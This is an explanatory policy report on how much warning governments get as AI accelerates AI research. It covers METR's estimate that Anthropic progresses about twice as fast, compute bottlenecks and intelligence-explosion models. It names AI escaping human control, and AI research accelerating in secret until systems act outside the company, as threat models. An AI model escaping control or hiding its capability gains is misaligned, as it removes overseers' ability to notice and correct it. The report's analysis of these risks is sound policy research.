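# How much warning governance gets before AI-assisted research reaches dangerous capabilities

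## What counts as warning time

Warning time is the period between the first sign that a technology is becoming dangerous and the last moment when someone could still prevent the harm. AI may be shortening it, because AI systems do a growing share of scientific research, especially the research that produces better AI systems. How much warning remains depends partly on how fast the research goes and what slows it down, and partly on how long institutions take to notice a danger and act on it.

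AI-assisted research is research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work, from reading papers and writing code to designing and running experiments. AI companies do a great deal of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies and tests advanced models, reports in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that companies have AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose ideas and test them, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Handing over a company's own research and engineering to AI in this way is usually called AI research automation. The extent of the automation varies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of an expert workshop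 at Georgetown University, uses a similar term for anything from a coding tool that saves an engineer an hour to a process that AI systems drive from end to end.

### Two routes to a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something an AI system, or people using it, can do that could cause harm on a very large scale. Examples are building a pandemic pathogen and escaping human control. AI-assisted research could produce such a capability in two ways.

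One way AI-assisted research could reach dangerous capabilities is by improving AI itself. More capable AI does more research, and the research yields more capable AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any feedback in which AI improves AI so fast that years of progress fit into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper of September 2026, explains why the loop might be strong. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but most accepted that it is possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues expect automation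 to weaken oversight even without an explosion, because researchers would understand less of a process that AI systems increasingly run, and everyone would have less time to notice a new ability and step in.

The other way is through the rest of science, where the danger lies in what the research produces and the AI itself may be harmless. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, pointed to biotechnology, where AI could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens with little expertise and readily available materials. More speculatively, they named manufacturing with atomic precision, which could make it much easier to develop weapons at scale. They expected AI to speed up research because software can work in parallel and at all hours, and so can explore far more hypotheses than human scientists. Their example of a breakthrough made this way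 was AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The two ways can combine, because a general-purpose model that comes out of automated AI research may also be better at helping someone design a pathogen. AISI counts biological misuse and offensive hacking among the abilities that faster AI research could bring sooner. It is unclear how readily skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Some of the workshop's participants found it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would succeed at much else. Others expected companies to need costly data from each new field first. If they do, Toner and colleagues point out, large effects outside the companies will lag behind heavy automation inside them, which could leave time for policy.

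### Why rules lag behind technology

The worry that law cannot keep up with technology predates AI-assisted research. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that regulators face a "pacing problem" as successive waves of technical change arrive at an exponential rate. His examples included robotics and biotechnology, and Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) put AI at the top of an updated list. Clarke and Whittlestone cite a case from the late nineteenth century, when power lines spread through New York City without regulation and a cluster of deaths followed.

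Their survey gives several reasons for the lag. Developers know more about a new technology than the officials who govern it. Companies pay better, so they attract the people a regulator would need. Interest groups lobby to keep their existing subsidies and loopholes. The Collingridge dilemma would remain even if officials were well paid and nobody lobbied. A technology is easiest to shape early on, when nobody can tell what it will do, and is hard to change by the time its effects are clear. Clarke and Whittlestone added that faster science would make all of this worse. They were writing in 2022, when their example of an AI research assistant was a literature review tool built on GPT-3. By 2025 the complaint was common among officials and experts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, quotes a participant who called the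 pacing problem "probably the greatest challenge" on the governance side.

### The usable-warning equation

"Lagging behind" is vague, and a few definitions make it possible to put numbers on it. An oversight body is any institution that could restrain the research: a regulator, a legislature, a government testing institute, or a company's own safety board. Lead time is the calendar time between the first observable signal and the arrival of the dangerous capability. Detection delay is the time between a signal existing and an oversight body knowing of it and believing it. Response time is what the body then needs to get an effective measure in place, so a statute that nobody yet enforces does not stop the clock. Usable warning is the remainder:

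usable warning = lead time − detection delay − response time

When the result falls below zero, the measure comes too late.

Faster research shortens the lead time. The acceleration factor is the number of months of progress, at some earlier reference pace, that now happen in one calendar month. Suppose a dangerous capability lies 24 months of progress away at the old pace. At an acceleration factor of 2, it arrives in 12 calendar months. Hearings, drafting and votes still take a legislature as long as they did before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the legislature needs 6 months to notice and believe the signal and 10 months to get a measure into force.

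| Acceleration factor | Lead time (months) | Delays (months) | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | −10 |

If the gap is G months at the old pace and the acceleration factor is a, the lead time is G/a. Usable warning reaches zero when a equals G divided by the sum of the two delays, which here is 24/16, or 1.5. A fairly modest speed-up can therefore eliminate a comfortable margin. The first doubling of the pace shortens the lead time by 12 months, and the second by only 6 more. Cutting a month from procedure adds a full month of usable warning at any pace, whereas if the gap turns out to be a month longer at the old pace, that adds only half a month when a is 2.

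A factor of 2 is plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, as Salvaggio reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The table assumes a constant pace, so it overstates the time a legislature has if research keeps speeding up during the interval. Toner and colleagues also warn that acceleration could widen the gap between the best systems inside companies and those the public can see, which would lengthen the detection delay as the lead time shrinks.

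### When the clock starts

People disagree about the "first observable signal" even when a company has written it down in advance.

Several AI companies have set early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels below the dangerous one that should trigger precautions in time. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI automation, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below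 2 and described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR, which had access to it, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. In early November Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public evidence that the company had crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Conditions for dating the crossing were about as favourable as one could expect, with a numerical criterion and outside reviewers who saw private data, yet the start of the warning period still varies by almost four months or more depending on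 which assessment one accepts.

Someone who chooses a different sign will get a different date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, suggest reassessing long timelines once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or once they can finish software projects of several weeks alone. Even if people agreed on a sign, they could still disagree about what it means. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each fit the other side's evidence into their own view. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress attributed this to a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress attributed it to poor software tools that someone would soon fix.

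This dispute matters less for usable warning than it might seem. Suppose a historian discovers that the first sign appeared three months earlier than previously thought. The lead time grows by three months, but the oversight body still became convinced of the danger on the same day, so the detection delay also grows by three months and the usable warning doesn't change. An earlier sign adds usable warning only if it convinces somebody earlier. Past milestones are discouraging on this point. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, but none of these events alone changed policy dramatically.

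### When the clock stops

Differences at the other end don't cancel, so each month of difference changes the result by a month. A capability first exists inside the company that trained the model. Customers may get it later, with safeguards, and later still it may appear in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

For security risks, Sarma and colleagues choose the earliest date. They argue that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so testing has to happen before release. They add that whether an ability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders depends on practical barriers as well as the model's technical potential.

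The right date probably depends on the harm. A system might escape human control before it is released. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. But a small group that wants to misuse a model has to wait for access unless it can steal the model.

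AISI has roughly measured that wait for hacking. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. At an acceleration factor of 2, the legislature in the table acts 4 months after the capability first exists. If the deadline is instead the arrival of an open-weight equivalent, the legislature acts between just in time and 3 months early, using the more recent gap. But AISI measures from a closed model's release, which leaves out any earlier months of internal use, and the gap in biology may be different.

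Secrecy may not delay availability for long. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, in some cases to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information, and AISI expects agents to get better at this. An agent that succeeds makes a restricted capability available without a leak or theft.

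### False alarms and missed ones

An oversight body could nearly eliminate its detection delay by treating every warning sign as real, but it would then spend much of its time restraining harmless research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

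There are respectable arguments for waiting to regulate. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1*, an article on the American Academy of Actuaries' website, defends some of the regulators' slowness because a technology's risks become clear only once it has spread and matured. Writing rules for an invention that then fails is wasted effort, and rules written too soon can be too strict or too lax. Sarma and colleagues add the downsides of excessive precaution in AI: compliance burdens that large firms bear more easily than small ones, obstacles to open-source development, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody pursues and so nobody can count. A missed warning could leave dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards. Everyone would see that failure, which is one reason the less visible downsides of precaution are easy to underweight.

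Suppose a false alarm does harm C, a missed danger does harm L, and the measure works if taken. Acting then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of danger exceeds C/(C + L). If a missed danger would do nineteen times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 20. But a large enough catastrophe drives the threshold towards zero, so the rule would justify acting on almost any chance of danger. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to arguments from unequal harms. They instead favour measures that would be worth having in any case, such as technical staff in government and the capacity to test models.

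Such measures make C small in the rule, so an oversight body can act on weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies did something similar in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards without waiting for proof. If only a measure with a large C would work, an oversight body will want more evidence first, and the faster research moves, the more progress happens while the body gathers it. At an acceleration factor of 2, research advances as much during a three-month study as it would have in six months at the old pace.

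## How much AI speeds up AI research, and how far computing power limits it

This report has so far used an acceleration factor of 2 as an example. The best public evidence that the real figure is close to 2 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, staff use of AI and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

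### The assessment of Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary from the following day, reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. Brinsa adds that most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared the central judgement. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, a qualification that some press coverage dropped. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

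The published number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale so that analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

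Where the true value falls in this range matters a lot to an oversight body. The legislature in the earlier example had a 24-month gap and 16 months of delays, so it broke even at an acceleration factor of 1.5, the bottom of METR's confidence interval.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Lead time (months) | Usable warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 21.8 | 5.8 |
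| All developers included | 1.4 | 17.1 | 1.1 |
| Lower end of the interval | 1.5 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 12.6 | −3.4 |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.8 | 8.6 | −7.4 |

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with data only on released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Data on unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain. Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

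METR is less sure how much of the acceleration comes from AI. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. An 80% share would mean that AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would by itself have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

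Progress in AI can accelerate without any automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This complicates METR's comparison. METR says its estimate could be too high for several reasons, including an unusually slow reference period, but reasoning models appeared partway through that period and, if anything, would have raised the baseline.

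Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said rival developers could use the details to speed up their own work. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that they also cover METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI. Even with the full evidence, people at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it, since much of it fitted several explanations.

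Bot Mutiny reports two further weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer; a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

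### How much of the work AI does alone

Anthropic has also published a more direct measure of AI research automation. It reported, as cited by GovAI, that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

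The rise is sharp, but automating 26% of the work would increase research output only modestly. If AI did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, researchers would have 74% of their old workload and could finish 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. By the same arithmetic, automating 50% of the work doubles their output, 90% multiplies it by 10, and 99% by 100. If the automated share climbed steadily, output would therefore grow slowly for a long time and then very fast, and an official who watched only output would find out late.

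AI also helps people with the work they still do, so 1.35 is too low an estimate of the total benefit. The tasks that AI handles alone are probably the less important ones. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting they could come soon.

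### Eight times the code

AI's help with research is easiest to count in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in a baseline period before AI wrote much of it. The company warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

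Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who was giving a personal opinion, tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code, measured against 2021 to 2024, implies for research as a whole. The simplest version of the argument treats research output as

R = C^α × N^(1−α)

where C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces (ideas, experimental designs, explanations to colleagues), and α is the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets α at one half and assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. R then rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this number the researcher uplift: AI is as useful as if every researcher did everything 2.8 times as fast.

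One might object that the formula builds in a particular view of how well code can replace thinking. If extra code is nearly useless without extra ideas to go with it, the uplift ought to be much smaller. Kwa's most interesting result is that it barely changes, so long as researchers divide their time sensibly. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can stand in for another. It equals 1 in the formula above, and lower values mean that the two inputs need each other more. Given eight times the code, Kwa's model implies the following:

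| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If research needs both code and ideas, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on ideas. Only an enormous speed-up in coding could then explain why they still produced eight times as much code, and a speed-up that large would have freed a great deal of time. If code can replace ideas, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a far smaller speed-up explains the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel, so the implied speed-up in research overall is similar in both cases.

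The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the new code resembles the old, because AI writes longer code. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If the true figure is 1.8, eight times as many lines is equivalent to only about 4.4 times as much code in the old style, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa argues that verbosity cannot explain the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Output then rose to 5.8 times the baseline in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring.

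People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. The model allows for some of this, since each extra line is worth less than the one before, but it assumes that researchers can tell when more code isn't worth writing, and they may not be able to. Developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had put too much weight on a single measure. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the case for an uplift above 2 no longer holds.

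Kwa's central estimate of the uplift was about 2.5, after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. In its April post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research also treated uplift as everyone working faster at everything, and judged an uplift of 4 very unlikely at that time.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

An uplift of 2.5 makes progress less than 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power, which AI assistance does not increase. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the speed of research is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5.

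Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to the uplift that must have produced it. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by what Anthropic calls "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms that get the same result from less computing. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so the multipliers had to supply all of the increase in overall growth. To double overall growth, they now have to grow three times as fast if they used to account for half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to account for two thirds. Cotra allows for error and takes a range of 2 to 3.

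Finding a compute multiplier takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months each new improvement takes more work than it would have at the start. Cotra's final figure is an uplift of about 10, as if everyone at Anthropic did ten days of work each day. The company's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12.

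That is far from Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa counted only help with coding, used data from the spring, and estimated the speed of research, while Cotra asks about overall capabilities. But the squaring also makes Cotra's number very sensitive to METR's. Suppose overall progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, which is the estimate with all developers included, and the multipliers previously supplied half of that progress. They would then need to grow 1.8 times as fast, and squaring 1.8 gives a labour uplift of only about 3 before the final penalty. The staff reports are weak support for 10, given how badly the developers in METR's trial judged their own speed.

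Even a figure of 3 or 4 would have surprised many people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, notes that the same systems cannot yet run a successful medium-sized internet business, and suggests that AI research may have more in common with mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than with work that needs all-round competence. If Linch is right, we can infer little about the speed of AI research from the absence of AI-run businesses.

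### When labour runs out of chips

Cotra's squaring assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, though each further reduction in compute takes more labour to offset. According to the bottleneck argument, labour cannot always do this. A bottleneck is an input that AI labour cannot easily replace, and the proposed bottleneck here is experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to try out research ideas. An AI system can propose a new training method and write the code for it in minutes. But testing the method still requires training a model with it, so a million AI researchers with good ideas would have to queue for the same chips.

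Economists describe the situation with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

Y is the rate of research progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, all measured as multiples of today's levels. The weight a sets the importance of labour, and p sets how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other. The elasticity used above is σ = 1/(1 − p). At p = 1, the two are perfect substitutes. As p approaches zero, the formula approaches the form Cotra uses, which multiplies a power of labour by a power of compute. When p is below zero, more of one input cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other.

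If K is fixed at 1 and L grows without limit, then for any negative p, L^p approaches zero and Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/p). With a = 0.5, that limit is 2 when p = −1 and 32 when p = −0.2. A cap of 2 would make an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware impossible. With a cap of 32, decades of progress could in principle still fit into a year.

| Research labour L | Y if p = −1 | Y if p = −0.2 | Y as p approaches 0 |
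|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no cap |

The top row shows why this is hard to settle by observation. With ten times the labour, a world with a cap of 32 and a world with no cap differ by only about an eighth, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The two differ clearly only once labour has grown a hundredfold or more, and by then most of the warning would be gone.

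METR's result may already count against the harshest case, p = −1. If compute multipliers really are arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, Y has passed the cap of 2 in that case. That inference would fail if Anthropic has also been adding experiment compute faster than it used to, or if labour carries more than half the weight (with a = 0.7, the cap is 3.3). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

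*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the one serious attempt to estimate from data how easily labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. It compiles figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fits two versions of the production function, which give opposite answers. In the baseline version, the compute input, K, is the amount of research compute. Labour and compute then come out as substitutes, so no cap applies. The other version adjusts for the growing size of the leading models. If an experiment is informative only when the test model is close to that size, the same chips can run fewer useful experiments each year. In this version, labour and compute come out as complements, so there is a cap.

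So the dispute depends on how far researchers can trust small experiments. Some improvements that work in a small model also work in a large one, but others stop working at scale or work only at scale. I doubt that more data like Whitfill and Wu's would settle the dispute, because labour and compute both grew throughout the decade they studied. Nobody has yet observed a company whose research labour grew a thousandfold while its supply of chips stayed the same.

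Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that limits on compute would slow an intelligence explosion only in its late stages. If p is around −0.2 or closer to zero, the cap is far above today's pace, and labour can grow a great deal before the cap matters. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This reply is strongest if small experiments are informative. If only experiments near the size of the leading models are informative, and the company spends its efficiency gains on making those models more capable, each useful experiment takes as much computing power as before.

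Experiment compute is only one of several possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds human judgement, if AI agents turn out to lack research taste, and the computing power needed to run AI researchers. L can therefore never be unlimited on fixed hardware, and running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. The paper also lists training compute and data, and data raises enough separate problems to need its own treatment.

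### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

There is a cap on how fast research can go. Below that cap, it is unclear whether progress would keep accelerating on its own once AI did all the research. Better software speeds up progress by letting a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but progress also slows as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Eth and Davidson compare the two forces with a parameter, r, the returns to software research. Each time total research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. Suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the quality of the software. To double software quality again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the AI researchers now work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

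If the first doubling takes four months and r is 2, the next takes 2.8 months and the one after that takes 2. At that pace, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than 14 months. That is impossible, so some other limit would take over first. At r = 1, every doubling takes four months. At r = 0.5, the first three take 4, 8 and 16 months, and the acceleration fades.

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's work on image recognition, where the computing needed to run a system at constant performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort in the field had doubled every 20 months, r would be 20/15, or 1.33. They conclude that across several fields, software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.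 r is therefore probably above 1, which makes an explosion on fixed hardware plausible, with far more capable systems within months.

These improvements, however, came while compute was growing quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on such growth. Some algorithms show their advantage only in large models, so a company with fixed training compute would miss part of the gain. If half of the measured improvement depended on scale, the same research effort would yield half as many doublings, and r would halve. An estimate of 1.33 would fall to 0.67, which means progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

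Experiment compute gives a similar correction. In the past, the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. If the two matter equally and only labour now grows, a doubling of labour amounts to half a doubling of total research input, which again halves r. The two corrections overlap, so applying both in full would probably be too pessimistic. When p is negative, though, the compute correction gets larger as labour grows. At p = −0.2, labour's share of the effect falls from a half at the start to 39% once labour has grown tenfold, and to 28% at a hundredfold. A field with an uncorrected r of 2.5 would begin with an effective r of 1.25 and drop just below 1 after a tenfold increase in labour, so its progress would accelerate at first, but the acceleration would then die out.

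Eth and Davidson also treat training time as a serious obstacle. A new model can take months to train, and it can't contribute to research until it is ready. A company could shorten its training runs as its algorithms improve, but the resulting models would be less capable than if they had trained for longer. Eth and Davidson expect training time to slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

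Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result by a different route. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This depends on two effects. The first is how much existing progress helps further progress or hinders it by making new ideas harder to find. The second is the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI improves algorithms. Each effect is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement caused by a 1% improvement in algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the two elasticities add up to more than 1. If AI does all the research and its effort is proportional to the quality of its software, this condition is the same as r > 1.

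They then attempt a rough calibration. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, which would double productivity every 5 points. From what companies have reported about their engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, which doubles productivity every 8 points. This is too little to sustain the loop, but the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and say they cannot exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

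The assumption of fixed hardware is deliberately severe. Companies keep buying chips, which Eth and Davidson say makes an explosion likelier than their analysis implies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector speeds up research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of compute, and that regulation could slow the use of AI in research even where the technology allows it.

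METR's doubling does not show which case applies. Progress can run at twice the old pace even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because people and chips are still being added from outside. On Cotra's account, progress would slow from that pace if AI stopped becoming more useful to researchers, because faster research uses up ideas more quickly.

For the legislature with the 24-month gap, a constant factor of 2 means the capability arrives in 12 months. If the factor falls back to 1 after six months, the capability arrives in 18, and a legislature that needs 16 months is in time. If the factor starts at 2 and doubles every six months, the capability arrives after about seven and a half months, before the legislature has put any measure into force. The three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first few months.

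## How far the need for real-world data slows AI down

AI research can also run short of data, and some of the data it needs may not exist until people use AI systems for real work. If AI has to learn that way, weak versions of each new ability will appear in public before strong ones and give an oversight body early warning. But outsiders may see little of a new ability until late in its development if AI can learn most of what it needs inside a company's data centre.

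### A speed limit set by the outside world

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is a prominent defender of the slower view. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. The same month, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, debated how fast AI can develop.

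Narayanan's argument starts from reliability. An agent that books travel can do well in a demonstration and still be useless, because real bookings are full of odd cases. Engineers currently write extra code to handle many of these. Narayanan expects AI to learn to handle them instead, but thinks it will often have to learn inside organisations, on real tasks. That is slow because the odd cases take time to turn up, and people may be reluctant to use the product while it still makes mistakes.

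Harmful errors slow AI progress further. A reader can throw away a bad report from a research tool, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake has already spent the money. Narayanan thought this explained why report-writing tools were more useful than shopping agents in 2025. Self-driving cars are the standard historical example. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, recounts that the game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars followed a similar path but took decades, because safety limited how much each version could learn on the road.

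If AI systems gain abilities through this kind of practice, dangers should emerge gradually, and society can build defences against weak systems before it faces strong ones. Narayanan gave three reasons to expect this. Progress is continuous by default, researchers can choose to keep it continuous, and without continuity policymakers would have nothing observable to go on, so their policies would resemble costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow. The third is a reason to hope for gradual progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will be gradual. Narayanan also accepted that a warning might not appear, most likely because nobody had made the right measurements.

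### Learning without the outside world

Cotra doubts that AI has to practise in the job it will do. Companies could instead train it on data that is cheap to collect, from games, code, simulations and their own internal work, and rely on the skills to transfer. In Cotra's illustration, ten million rounds of practice on video games might cut the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer or machine-learning engineer from ten million to 10,000. A company would probably need mass deployment to collect ten million records of long professional tasks, but it could buy 10,000.

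Narayanan and Cotra also disagree about why capable systems are unreliable. Narayanan thinks the gap between capability and reliability will probably take a long time to close. Cotra thinks the systems lack one or two abilities, chiefly noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. In her view, once AI matched people at those, it might become reliable in many fields at about the same time.

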